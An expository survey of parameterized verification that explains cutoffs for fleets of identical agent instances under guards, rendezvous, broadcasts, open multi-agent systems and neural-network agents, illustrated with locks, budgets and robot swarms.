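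The opposite kind of guard, called disjunctive, requires that *some* other instance is in a given state. For example, an instance may start a deployment only if another one is in the state "tests passed". If a proof removes that other instance, the deployment can't start. The smaller fleet therefore needs, for each different guard, an instance that moves into a state satisfying the guard and stays there. Jacobs and Sakr obtain a cutoff of g + k + 1, where g is the number of different guards and k is the number of instances the property refers to. For a template with 40 states and three different guards, the cutoff for a property of two instances is 6. Earlier bounds used the number of states in place of g and would give 43.

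The stand-ins have to be able to stay where they are. But proving many liveness properties requires assuming that every instance keeps moving, and under that assumption Jacobs and Sakr's cutoff for the same example rises to 40 + 3 + 2 = 45.

Time limits can increase the number of instances a run needs. Suppose a test result expires after ten minutes and the instance has to leave "tests passed". One instance can no longer keep the guard satisfied by staying in that state, so a long run may need several instances to take turns there. André and colleagues cite a proof by Spalazzi and Spegni that cutoffs do not always exist for templates with clocks, but do exist if no state that appears in a guard has a time limit. For templates that meet this condition, André and colleagues compute a summary of everything a single instance can do in a fleet of any size, which avoids building a fleet of cutoff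 size. They extend this method to some templates that have one clock and do have such time limits.

Checking whether some instance can be blocked forever can also require larger fleets. Jacobs and Sakr show that, for "all others" guards in general, a cutoff for this check must grow at least with the square of the template's size.

### Handing a job to one other instance

In a *rendezvous*, two instances change state together. A job queue works this way if a dispatcher gives each job to one idle worker. The dispatcher's "hand over" step and the worker's "accept" step happen at the same moment, and no other instance takes part.

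*Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) gives automatic methods for checking the behaviour of a single process in such systems. For any number of identical processes, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the template. If there is also one control process, like the dispatcher, checking takes double exponential time.

The problem is easier when all instances are identical, because separate runs can take place side by side. If a run with five instances brings one of them to a certain state, ten copies of that run in a fleet of fifty bring ten instances there. A large enough fleet can therefore always supply the partners a meeting needs, so an algorithm can list the reachable states by repeatedly adding any state that instances can reach by meeting in states already listed. This argument fails when there is a dispatcher, because the fleet has only one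 and ten copies of the run would need ten.

A small change in the question can also make it much harder to answer. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) point out in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy* that an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a fleet of some size can have *at least* one instance in a given state. Determining whether it can have *exactly* one is a non-elementary problem, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time an algorithm needs.

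### Can an algorithm tell whether a cutoff exists?

Horn and Sangnier asked this question for rendezvous systems. Their cutoff is a fleet size such that every fleet of that size or larger *can* bring all its instances to a final state. In the job queue, this could mean that the fleet can shut down with no worker left waiting for a partner, but it would not guarantee that every run ends this way.

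Horn and Sangnier proved that whether a cutoff exists is decidable. The problem is non-elementary when there is a leader, such as a dispatcher, and their algorithm for the leaderless case needed exponential space. Balasubramanian and colleagues later found a polynomial-time algorithm for the leaderless case, and another for the variant in which a bounded number of instances may be left behind.

Both papers rely on a simple fact about fleets without a leader: a cutoff exists exactly when two consecutive sizes, n and n + 1, can both succeed. In that case n² is a cutoff. To see why, take a fleet of m instances, where m is at least n², and divide m by n to get a quotient q and a remainder r. Then r is less than n and q is at least n, so q − r is positive. The fleet can split into q − r groups of n and r groups of n + 1, because

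(q − r) × n + r × (n + 1) = qn + r = m.

If a fleet can be split into groups that can each shut down cleanly on their own, the whole fleet can too. For example, if fleets of 4 and 5 can shut down cleanly, so can every fleet of 12 or more, since 12 = 4 + 4 + 4, 13 = 4 + 4 + 5, 14 = 4 + 5 + 5, 15 = 5 + 5 + 5, and any larger fleet is one of these plus groups of 4.

Balasubramanian and colleagues check quickly whether such sizes exist by first allowing fractional steps, such as a third of a meeting. This turns much of the problem into linear equations, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Multiplying a fractional solution by a large enough number turns it into a real run of a larger fleet. That number can be exponential in the size of the template, and so can their bound on the cutoff. So an algorithm may establish in seconds that a cutoff exists, even though the cutoff is much too large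 to check.

### Posting to a shared channel

In a *broadcast*, one instance sends a message and all the others react to it at once. A shared channel that every instance reads is an example, if delivery is immediate in the model.

Safety is decidable for broadcasts because adding instances to a fleet never prevents a step, and after the step the larger fleet still has at least as many instances in each state as the smaller one would. An algorithm therefore only needs to track the smallest dangerous combinations, such as "three instances in state X". It works backwards from these, finding the smallest combinations that lead to them in one step, then in two, and so on. It eventually stops because any infinite list of combinations contains one with at least as many instances in every state as an earlier one, which adds nothing new.

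"Eventually" can be a very long time. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2024) describes the problem as Ackermann-hard. The term comes from the Ackermann function, which grows faster than every primitive recursive function, meaning any function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits.

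The cutoffs that Jaber and colleagues warn about are enormous because no primitive recursive formula can give them. If one could, an algorithm could check every fleet up to the cutoff and finish in primitive recursive time, which is impossible.

Guillou and colleagues found that the problem becomes far easier if no state allows an instance both to send and to receive. Checking whether any instance can reach a given bad state then takes polynomial time. Checking whether a fleet can reach a given *combination* of states is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder, but it is still much easier than the general problem. An agent that works for a while and then waits for messages could fit this restriction, as long as it ignores the channel while it works.

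Which agents receive each message also matters. If a message reaches only the sender's neighbours in a fixed network, the problem becomes undecidable, according to *Reconfiguration and Message Losses in Parameterized Broadcast Networks* (2019), because chains of nodes can store the values of counters. Aminof and colleagues cite a result that the problem is decidable again if the network has no long paths, as in a star. A fleet that shares one channel is therefore easier to verify than one with many overlapping private channels.

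### Moving the whole fleet in one step

Jaber and colleagues combine most of these forms of communication in a single model. In each step, a fixed number of instances act as senders, and all the others react in the same way. A broadcast has one sender, while a rendezvous has two and leaves the other instances' states unchanged. Some steps allow "up to k" senders, which can represent an election. A step can also have a guard that requires every instance to be in one of a specified set of states.

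The main example is a network of smoke detectors that should choose at most two detectors to call the fire department. Each detector has five states: Env, Ask, Idle, Pick and Report. A detector that detects smoke moves from Env to Ask. Any detector in Ask can then broadcast an alarm, which moves all detectors in Ask to Pick and all those in Env to Idle. In the election that follows, up to two detectors move from Pick to Report and the rest move to Idle. A reset then returns all detectors to Env.

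If two of five detectors notice smoke, the numbers in the five states change as follows:

| Moment | Env | Ask | Idle | Pick | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors have noticed smoke | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the alarm | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the election | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| After the reset | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same template would suit a fleet of agents that should page an engineer about an outage without sending hundreds of duplicate messages.

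With guards of this type, one extra instance in the wrong state can block the whole fleet. Combining broadcasts with unrestricted guards of this type makes safety undecidable. Jaber and colleagues therefore require, roughly, that any step that moves its senders into the states some guard permits also moves all the receivers there. Extra instances then can't block a later step. The detectors meet this requirement because they move from one phase to the next together.

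They then look for templates with the smallest possible cutoff. The property is violated when at least m instances are in a bad state at the same time. A fleet with fewer than m instances can't violate it, so m is the best cutoff one can hope for. They prove that m is a cutoff if every path from the starting state to the bad state consists of steps an instance can take without help from another. The instance may move on its own, send a broadcast or take part in an "up to k" election. It may also receive a broadcast if the message moves the receiver exactly as it moves the sender, because the receiver could have sent the broadcast itself.

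The detectors don't satisfy this condition, because the alarm and the election can each move a detector into Idle. A more lenient version lets an instance leave the path if it could have stayed on it by moving on its own, or if it can always get back. The detectors meet this version because a detector in Env could have moved to Ask before the alarm, and one that loses the election returns to Env at the next reset. A violation requires three detectors in Report, so the cutoff is 3.

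A computer can check these conditions on the template in polynomial time. All seven protocols that had exceeded the time limit with more than nine processes satisfied one version of the conditions, with cutoffs between 2 and 5. Checking the lock service Chubby, with 9 states and a cutoff of 2, took 0.12 seconds. Checking a landing protocol for small aircraft, with 26 states and a cutoff of 5, took 17.1 seconds.

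The two-loop template from the first section is an example without such conditions, and it needs 16 instances to reach its target. The first signal puts one instance at the start of the three-state loop and all the others at the start of the five-state loop. The target becomes reachable when the instances in both loops are at their last states. This takes a number of further signals that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, and the smallest such number is 14. One more signal then takes an instance to the target, for a total of 1 + 14 + 1 = 16 signals, each from a different sender.

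The table below matches each form of communication with a part of a fleet that might use it. Here k is the number of instances the property refers to, and m is the number of instances that must be in a bad state to count as a violation.

| Communication | Example in a fleet | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Token without data, in a ring | Lease that instances hold in turn | 2k, or less for neighbours |
| Token with a bit that the holder chooses | Lease with a status field | No computable formula |
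| "All others" guards | Lock on a file | k + 1, if there are no deadlocks |
| "Some other" guards | Deployment that waits until any instance has passed the tests | k + 1 + the number of different guards |
| Rendezvous | Job queue that gives each job to one worker | For a clean shutdown without a dispatcher, at most exponential in the template's size, if one exists |
| Broadcast | Channel that every instance reads | Can exceed every primitive recursive function of the template's size |
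| Global synchronization | Election of at most two instances to page an engineer | m, under the conditions of Jaber and colleagues |

### A budget that ten agents cannot overspend

Even with very simple communication, the numbers in a property can make the cutoff large. Suppose the instances buy computing time from a shared budget of 100, and a shared record shows how much they have spent. An instance reads the record and, if at least 10 is left, spends 10 on computing time and then writes the new total. Each instance buys at most once. Reading, buying and writing are separate steps, so other instances can act in between. The property is that the instances together never spend more than 100.

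Ten instances can never overspend, because ten purchases cost exactly the budget of 100, but eleven can. If all eleven read the record before any of them writes to it, each finds the full budget available, and together they spend 110. Overspending is possible even if only two instances collide. Nine can buy one after another, bringing the recorded total to 90, and the last two can then both read the record before either writes. In a larger fleet the extra instances can do nothing, so any fleet of 11 or more can overspend, and the cutoff is 11.

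Tests with ten instances can't detect this bug, and they would pass even if the programmer had deleted the budget check. Even if the instances collided in every test and left a record showing 10 after ten purchases, they would have spent only 100. More tests wouldn't help, and neither would a model checker that checked every possible order of steps, because a fleet of ten is safe. With a budget of 10,000, the first failure would need 1,001 instances.

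The failure needs eleven purchases, but two instances are enough to make them if each can buy any number of times. They make nine purchases one at a time until the record shows 90, then both read it and both buy. One instance alone can't overspend, because it always reads the total it last wrote. If each instance can buy at most five times, overspending takes at least three instances, since two can make only ten purchases.

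Testers can therefore find the bug efficiently by letting test instances buy repeatedly, even if real instances will buy only once. Any overspending run they find could also happen in the real fleet, with a separate instance making each purchase.

Another way is to check the stricter property that the record equals the amount spent whenever no purchase is in progress. Two instances can break this with one purchase each, if both read 0, both buy and both write 10. The record then shows 10 when they have spent 20.

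To fix the bug, the orchestration software can read the record, check it and add 10 in a single step, before letting the instance buy. The record then never exceeds 100, and the amount spent never exceeds the record, however many instances are running.

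## Multi-agent models, and instances that join or leave during a run

So far the number of instances has been unknown but fixed. Models that let it change during a run appear in research on *multi-agent systems*, which are groups of programs or machines that each act on their own, such as robot swarms or bidders in an auction. Researchers in this field use templates and environments much like those above, but they also state properties about what each agent knows.

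### What it means for an agent to know something

In an *interpreted system*, each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a *protocol* that lists the actions it may take in each state, and a rule that gives its next state. The environment has the same parts. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) treats local states as private and actions as public, so agents can react to each other's actions but can't see each other's states.

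An agent *knows* a statement if the statement is true in every reachable joint state where the agent has its current local state. The agent doesn't need to reason or have beliefs. In a fleet of two copies of the lock template, for example, instance 1 is editing in two of the eight reachable joint states. Instance 2 isn't editing in either of them, so instance 1 knows that instance 2 isn't editing. Instance 1 is idle in three joint states, and the lock is free in two of these and held in the third, so an idle instance doesn't know whether the lock is free. In a fleet of one, an idle instance does know the lock is free, because no other instance can hold it, so adding instances can take knowledge away.

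A common requirement in this field is that an agent using a shared resource *knows* that no other agent is using it. This adds nothing to mutual exclusion, because if two instances can never edit at once, then instance 2 isn't editing in any reachable state where instance 1 is, which is what knowledge requires. Knowledge matters more in properties such as "once a change is live, every instance knows it", which can fail even if the change always goes live.

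### Cutoffs for agents that share an environment

Between 2013 and 2016, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed cutoffs for interpreted systems with any number of agents. Their paper *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* uses a model in which one action happens at a time. Each action involves one agent alone, as when an instance starts waiting; one agent and the environment, as when an instance takes the lock; or all the agents and the environment, as when the whole fleet starts a new phase.

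Some of these systems have no single cutoff for all properties about two agents. In one example, an agent can visit a certain state only after another agent has moved to a dead end, so every visit uses up an agent. The property "if one agent makes c − 1 visits, no other agent ever makes a visit" holds with c agents, because the visits use up all the others, but fails with c + 1. Since c can be any number, no cutoff works for all properties of this kind.

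Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore test whether the agent template and the environment fit together, using a system with only one agent and the environment. Whenever the agent can reach a point where its protocol offers a joint action with the environment, the environment has to allow that action. They call this a *shared-simulation*, because the environment can copy each of the agent's joint actions. They also assume that the environment allows each joint action in only one of its states.

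If the templates pass, then once an agent starts interacting with the environment, no other agent can do so until the environment returns to its earlier state. Kouvaros compares such an environment to a controller that gives one agent at a time access to shared resources. The agents that a property doesn't mention then have no lasting effect on the others, and the cutoff is the number of agents the property mentions or 2, whichever is larger.

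The lock template passes the test because a lone instance always finds the lock free when it wants to take it and held when it wants to release it. For mutual exclusion this gives a cutoff of 2, the same as the deletion argument. The version with the backup file fails because an instance can write to the backup only while another instance holds the lock, which never happens when an instance runs alone. This failure is correct, since the version's cutoff is 3, not 2. It also shows that a system can fail the test and still have a cutoff.

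Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on a standard example, the *train-gate controller*. Any number of trains run on circular tracks that pass through one tunnel, and a controller sets a traffic light to green or red so that only one train is in the tunnel at a time. The trains correspond to instances, the tunnel to the editing state and the light to the lock. With n trains the system has (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable joint states, which is 8 for two trains and about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ for sixty. An ordinary model checker took 22 minutes for sixty trains and ran out of time after an hour with eighty. The cutoff method proved mutual exclusion for any number of trains in less than 0.1 seconds.

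Kouvaros later extended the method to several kinds of agent, each with its own template. The table shows the cutoffs, where m is the number of agents of a given kind that the property refers to. The cutoff is always at least one agent of each kind.

| What agents can do besides acting alone | Simulation test | Cutoff for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Act one at a time with the environment, or all together | Required | m |
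| Act one at a time with the environment, or with an agent of another kind that stays in its state | Required | m + the number of states in which this kind lets others act |
| Act together with all agents of the same kind, or all together | Not required | m |

The middle row includes extra agents for the same reason that Jacobs and Sakr's cutoff for "some other" guards does. In a model of robots that search for food, robots have one such state and food sources have two, so a property about one robot and one food source has a cutoff of 2 robots and 3 food sources. Kouvaros notes that the simulation requirement makes it hard to model some important systems, including cache coherence protocols.

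### A swarm that works with two robots and fails with three

When all agents must take an action together, one extra agent in the wrong state can block the whole fleet, the same difficulty as in the previous section.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) starts from a counter abstraction. The abstraction individually tracks the agents that the property mentions, and for all the others it records only which states contain at least one of them. If the property holds in the abstraction, it holds in every larger system.

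If the property fails in the abstraction, the failure may not occur in any real system. The method then tries increasingly large systems until it finds a stable cutoff, which is a size c at which the real system can do everything relevant that the abstraction can and extra agents can always catch up in time for the next joint action. Some swarms have no stable cutoff, so the search may never end.

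Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to Alpha, an algorithm meant to keep a swarm of robots together. A robot counts as connected if enough other robots are within range of its wireless sensor. A connected robot moves forward. If it loses its connection, it turns round and heads back until it is connected again, then turns left or right at random and carries on. The robots moved on a grid of 5 × 5 squares whose opposite edges join up, and their sensors had a range of one square. The property was that each robot knows it will be connected infinitely often.

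The method found a cutoff of 3 after about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. A direct check of seven robots ran out of time. The property holds with two robots but fails with one or three. Because the cutoff is 3, it also fails with every larger number. In the failing run with three robots, two go east together and the third goes west. The third loses its connection and turns round, but it then goes east at the same speed as the other two and never catches up.

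### Emergence thresholds

Some properties are supposed to appear only when a group is large enough. An *emergence threshold* for a property is a number of agents at and above which the property always holds. The fleet where each change needs approval from two other instances has a threshold of 3 for being able to get a change approved. The voting fleet has no threshold for avoiding ties, because a vote can tie whenever the number of instances is even.

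If a property holds at a stable cutoff, the cutoff is also an emergence threshold. If the property fails there, it has no threshold.

*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, a second paper from 2015 by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, gives a method that always determines, for a certain kind of swarm, whether a threshold exists. In such a swarm, all the robots act at the same time, and each reacts to which actions occur within its range but not to how many robots take them. An extra robot can then follow another and copy it without affecting the other robots, so a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can.

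The method calculates how many robots a swarm needs before adding more makes no difference to the property. It follows the possible runs of an abstraction, cuts each one off once further repeats of a loop could not affect the property, and adds up the robots these runs need. Checking one swarm of that size then shows whether the property holds for all larger ones. The calculation is possible because it covers one property at a time, whereas the cutoffs above have to work for every property about a given number of agents.

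For Beta, another algorithm for keeping robots together, the calculation gave a threshold of 16 robots on a 5 × 5 grid. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually become permanently connected to all the others. The property fails with 16 robots, so it also fails with any larger number. This result doesn't show whether the property holds in smaller swarms, and the calculated threshold may not be the smallest valid one. If robots make random choices, a threshold can instead concern the probability that the property holds.

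For some designs, the share of working agents matters more than their number. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano calculate the smallest proportion of faulty agents that can break a property. For a fleet of AI agents, this could show what share of instances can ignore a rule without breaking the property, provided the company can describe in advance what a faulty instance might do.

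### Checking safety without a cutoff

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) proves safety for any number of agents without looking for a cutoff. The method stores each of the agents' variables in an array of unlimited length, with agent j's value at position j. It searches backwards from a formula for the bad states, and an SMT solver checks whether the search has reached a possible starting state.

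One example from Felli and colleagues is a cannon that defends a position against robots. To reach the position, the robots have to pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other. This defence works against any number of robots if each shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, but if a shot may destroy only some of them, two robots that arrive together can get through. Both versions can be modelled with the same templates, and differ only in whether all the agents have to take part in a joint action or some can stay out. A proof about a fleet can therefore depend on whether every instance receives each message.

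The backward search works for systems that fail the simulation test, and it always finishes if the guards and the bad states meet a condition that Felli and colleagues call locality. It checks only safety, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio's cutoffs also cover liveness and knowledge. Felli and colleagues say their model can represent agents that join and leave.

### Letting instances join and leave

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, study joining and leaving directly. They call a system *open* if agents can enter or leave it during a run. A run starts with the environment alone, and each step is one of the following:

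- **Joint action.** The environment and all the agents present act according to their templates.
- **Joining.** A new agent appears in the initial state, with an identity number that no agent has had before in this run.
- **Leaving.** One agent disappears, and the other agents and the environment stay exactly as they are.

Agents can join or leave at any moment. A designer who wants newcomers to wait can give them an initial state that they exit only through a particular joint action. An agent always leaves abruptly, without finishing its work or notifying the environment.

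Properties can refer to whether an agent is *alive*, meaning present in the system. An agent that has left has no local state, so any statement that it is in a particular state is false. "Instance 1 and instance 2 are not both editing" is therefore true as soon as one of them has left. But "an instance that has reached the goal stays there" would become false if the instance left, so it needs the condition "as long as it is alive".

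Kouvaros and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every open system and every property in their language, whether the property holds. Their proof uses a *lossy counter machine*, which is like the two-counter machine in the previous section except that its counters can drop at any time. The environment runs the machine's program, and agents store the counters. To add one to a counter, the environment acts together with an agent that isn't storing anything yet, waiting for one to join if necessary. When an agent storing part of a counter leaves, the counter drops.

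The environment can raise the counters to any values and go to any instruction before the program runs. The property is that the program always reaches a halting state from any starting point. No algorithm can decide this for every lossy counter machine, so none can decide it for every open system.

That is a liveness property, and safety is easier. Suppose a violation means that at least a certain number of instances are in certain states, as it does for mutual exclusion. Because any instance can leave at any time, a large fleet can lose its extra instances and then do whatever a smaller fleet could. Extra instances therefore can't prevent a violation, and the backward search that works for broadcasts also works here. This holds even when one instance could block all the others in a fleet of fixed size, because here the blocking instance can leave.

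### Turning an open system into one of fixed size

To reuse existing methods, Kouvaros and colleagues turn the open system into an ordinary parameterized one by adding two states to the template, *wait* for agents that haven't joined yet and *dead* for agents that have left. Every agent starts in *wait* and can join at any time, which takes it to the template's original initial state. It can leave from any of the original states, which takes it to *dead*, where it stays. An agent in *wait* or *dead* doesn't affect the others.

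With this change, the lock template has five states instead of three. If 400 instances join the open fleet during a run, some of them after others have left, that run corresponds to a run of a fixed system with 400 instances, most of which are in *wait* or *dead* at any given time. Conversely, every run of the fixed system becomes a run of the open one if we treat its join and leave actions as real arrivals and departures. A property therefore holds in the open system exactly when it holds in the modified fixed system for every n.

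This doesn't make the problem decidable, because the modified system still has to be checked at every size. Kouvaros and colleagues study two classes of system for which there are ways to do that check.

In *collective* systems, an agent's next state depends on its current state and on the set of actions that occur in a step, including its own, but not on who takes them or how many agents take each one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already shown that such systems are decidable when the number of agents is fixed but unknown, so the *wait* and *dead* states make the open version decidable too.

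Mutual exclusion is impossible in a collective system. Suppose an instance can take the lock when it is the only one to try. If two instances in the same state try in the same step, the set of actions is the same as when one tries, so both succeed. A collective model could still suit instances that read a shared status page showing that someone has reported an error.

*Interleaved* systems, in which one kind of action happens at a time, can have locks. They use the same forms of action as the train-gate controller, and verifying them remains undecidable in general. Kouvaros and colleagues also warn that a system may have a cutoff while its version with *wait* and *dead* has none. An instance that joins late can be in a state that no instance would still be in if all had started together, and this can block a joint action or make new behaviour possible.

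They show that the cutoff survives if newcomers enter only when a new phase begins. An agent's initial state must allow every action that all agents take together, and no others. Each of these joint actions must also be possible in exactly one other state, and must lead to the same next state from both. A newcomer then can't act before the next phase begins or block that phase, and once it begins, the newcomer is in the same state as every other agent. An operator could arrange this by having the fleet work in rounds and holding new instances back until the next round starts.

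The procedure for interleaved systems combines these results:

1. Add *wait* and *dead* to the template, and try existing methods for fixed but unknown numbers of agents on the result. If they give an answer, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a cutoff c of the original system, and check that newcomers enter only at the start of a phase.
3. If both succeed, check the modified system with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c agents. If the property holds at all these sizes, it holds for the open system, and if it fails at any of them, it fails for the open system.
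4. If either fails, stop without an answer.

Every answer the procedure gives is correct, but it may not give one.

Kouvaros and colleagues built these methods into a tool and tested it on two examples. The first was a group of robots on a track with four positions. Each robot has a position sensor that can be off by one, and it has to stop in the goal region, positions 2 and 3, without reaching the forbidden position 4. The tool proved that a robot in the goal region stays there as long as it is alive, that every robot always knows no other robot can ever enter the forbidden position, and that every robot that has stopped is in the goal region. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds to build.

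The second example was the train-gate controller, now with trains that join and leave. Both examples are small; this model had 45 reachable states, and the tool built it in 0.0023 seconds.

### The train that disappears in the tunnel

The tool confirmed two safety properties of the train-gate controller. There are never two trains in the tunnel at once, and the light is red whenever a train is inside. It also found that a liveness property fails: a red light doesn't always turn green again. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that a train can leave the system while it is in the tunnel. Only a train that exits the tunnel can turn the light green, so the light then stays red forever.

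The light could also stay red even if no train ever disappeared, because in the version of the model that the paper writes out, a train in the tunnel may wait at every step. We could rule this out by assuming that every train in the tunnel eventually exits, but that assumption doesn't help with a train that has disappeared, because it can no longer exit.

The configuration fleet gets stuck in the same way if the orchestration software shuts down an instance that is holding the lock, as in the first section. One such shutdown is enough, however many instances are running, and starting new ones only makes the queue longer.

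For a fixed fleet, the inductive invariant for the lock was that either the lock is free and nobody is editing, or the lock is held and *exactly* one instance is editing. A departure can break this invariant by leaving the lock held with nobody editing. If we replace "exactly one" with "at most one", every step preserves the invariant, including joining and leaving. The new invariant still implies mutual exclusion, so the fleet remains safe. But it also allows the state in which the fleet is stuck, so a company that checked only safety would get a correct proof for a service that can stop working.

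A time limit can free the lock when an instance leaves without releasing it, but it can also free the lock while a slow instance is still editing. A second instance can then take the lock and break mutual exclusion. The environment therefore has to distinguish a slow instance from one that has left.

In a model where all agents act in step, it is easy to detect that the lock holder has left. Each editing instance can take a "still editing" action at every step, and if that action is missing, the holder must have left. In a real fleet, the message may just be late. A safer repair is to number each grant of the lock and attach the number to every write. When the time limit passes, the software gives the lock to the next instance under a new number and from then on refuses any write with an old number. Two instances may then believe they hold the lock, but only one of them can change the file.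 The property to prove is now that every accepted write comes from the current holder, rather than that two instances never edit at once.

### Fleets that never stop starting new instances

Kouvaros and colleagues allow any finite number of agents to join during a run, but exclude runs in which agents join infinitely often. They point out that any physical system meets this restriction, since only finitely many drones will ever exist. The translation to a system of fixed size depends on this restriction, because a run with infinitely many joins doesn't fit into a system with n agents for any n. They also think any decidable version of the problem will probably need a similar restriction.

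Software isn't limited as drones are, because an operator can start a new instance for every ticket for as long as the service exists, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last. Does a proof that doesn't cover endless arrivals still apply to such a fleet?

A safety proof that covers only runs with finitely many joins also holds for runs with infinitely many, under the mild condition that a run can always continue without further joins. Suppose a run with infinitely many joins contains a violation, such as two instances editing at once at step 5,000. At most 5,000 instances have joined by then. We can keep the first 5,000 steps and continue the run with no further joins. The new run contains the same violation but has only finitely many joins, so the proof would already have ruled it out.

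The condition is that a run can always continue without new arrivals. If a model could get stuck until another instance joined, its only infinite runs would have infinitely many joins. Excluding those runs would leave none, and every safety property would hold only because there was nothing to check. Kouvaros and colleagues' model can easily meet the condition because all the instances can leave, after which the environment only has to be able to keep taking steps forever, even if it just idles.

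Endless arrivals can break a liveness property that holds whenever only finitely many instances join. Suppose the software gives the lock to newly started instances first, and older ones wait until no newcomer wants it. Suppose also that every instance releases the lock before it stops, and that the older instances take turns fairly. If only finitely many instances ever join, the newcomers eventually run out and every older instance gets its turn. The property "every waiting instance eventually edits" therefore holds in every run the method covers, whether 10 or 10 million instances join. But if a new instance always starts waiting before the current one finishes, an older instance can wait forever.

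Allowing only finitely many joins in a run can also make a working design look broken. Suppose each instance handles one ticket and then stops, and tickets keep coming. After the last instance joins, a ticket eventually arrives that no instance handles, so "every ticket eventually gets handled" fails. Assuming that the software keeps starting new instances doesn't fix this, because no run with finitely many joins meets that assumption. Any property would therefore hold under it, whether or not the design works.

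If the fleet has a limit on how many instances can run at the same time, as most services do, we can avoid this problem by modelling each slot in which an instance can run as an agent, instead of each instance. A slot is either empty or contains an instance, and it can fill and empty any number of times. Kouvaros and colleagues mention that a template can represent agents that alternate between active and inactive in this way. The number of slots stays fixed during a run, and a cutoff, if there is one, covers every possible number of slots.

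Three slots are enough for a model checker to find the problem with the lock that favours newcomers. An older instance can wait forever in one slot while new instances keep starting in the other two, each beginning to wait before the one in the other slot has finished. The properties have to refer to the instance currently in a slot, not just the slot. Otherwise, if an instance stopped without ever getting the lock and its replacement made an edit, that edit could count as success for the first instance.

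## Agents that contain a neural network

The proofs so far depend on reading the agent's rules. The deletion argument for the lock worked because we could see that an idle instance can start waiting whether the lock is free or held. A neural network has no such rules. It multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. We can't tell by looking at the weights which inputs lead to which action. The inputs and outputs are also real numbers, so an agent that contains a network can have infinitely many states.

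Researchers can still verify small networks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended this verification to systems with any number of agents, which no earlier method for agents with neural networks had covered.

### A network that perceives and rules that act

In their template, an agent's local state has two parts. The private part holds facts such as the agent's health, and the *percept* is the network's summary of the agent's situation. In each step, every agent takes an action that hand-written rules allow in its local state. Another hand-written rule then updates the private part, and the network computes a new percept from the agent's own state and the state of the environment. The network affects the agent's choice of action only through the percept, though the rules may allow only one action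 for a given percept.

The main example is a game in which agents can guard a colony or rest. An agent that guards loses some health, and an agent that rests gains some if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses health, and an agent with no health left dies. The neural network determines whether an agent volunteers, and only agents that volunteer have the option to guard.

These are collective systems, as in the previous section, so agents react to which actions occur in a step, not to how many agents take them. Such systems therefore can't model a lock. Kouvaros and colleagues leave models where agents act one at a time to future work.

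In return, an extra agent can copy another without affecting the rest, like the extra robots in the previous section. This still works when agents contain a network, because the network gets the same inputs for both agents and computes the same percept. A larger fleet can therefore do everything a smaller one can, whatever the network's weights are, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network.

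### Why the number of steps has a limit

This method checks properties over a fixed number of steps, such as "in every run, agents 1 and 2 are alive after five steps". It covers any number of agents for that many steps, whereas ordinary model checking covers runs of any length with a fixed number of agents. A five-step guarantee would be of little use to the company with the configuration file, because its service runs for months.

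The limit is there because verification without one is undecidable. Kouvaros and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves it for agents that remember earlier observations.

A single agent can cause the problem on its own. In the token ring, simulating a two-counter machine required a whole ring of instances because each could store only one bit per counter. A real number can store a counter of any size. If x is 1/2ᵃ when the counter is at a, then adding one to the counter halves x, subtracting one doubles x, and the counter is at zero exactly when x is 1. A single neuron can test for zero by computing max(0, 2x − 1), which is 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 1/2 or less. An agent that stores two such numbers can therefore run any computer program.

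If a run has only k steps, each agent evaluates its network only k times, and a finite set of equations can describe everything that happens.

### One agent that stands for all the others

If a property refers to m agents, the method models each of them individually, as the abstraction for robot swarms did. A single *zero-one agent* replaces all the others and records only which local states they occupy.

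In the version of the game that Kouvaros and colleagues tested, guarding lowers an agent's health by 2, resting raises it by 1, and a step without a guard lowers everyone's health by 3. Agents start with 3 health and can have at most 4. The zero-one agent therefore starts with one occupied state, "health 3, volunteers". In the first step, the agents it stands for may all guard, all rest, or split between the two. If they split, those that guard drop to 1 and those that rest rise to 4, so two states are now occupied. The zero-one agent doesn't record how many agents are in each state.

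Three theorems connect this abstract model to real fleets:

1. The abstract model simulates every fleet of at least m + 1 agents. Whatever the extra agents do, the zero-one agent can copy it by marking the states they occupy.
2. For every number of steps b, some real fleet can simulate the abstract model for b steps.
3. Every fleet simulates every smaller fleet that has at least m agents, because the additional agents can copy existing ones.

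The fleet that simulates the abstract model may have to grow with b. For example, suppose each agent in a starting state can either stay or leave for good. With the zero-one agent, some agents can leave and others stay at every step, forever. A fleet of n agents can do this for at most n − 1 steps, because at least one agent leaves at each step and at least one must remain.

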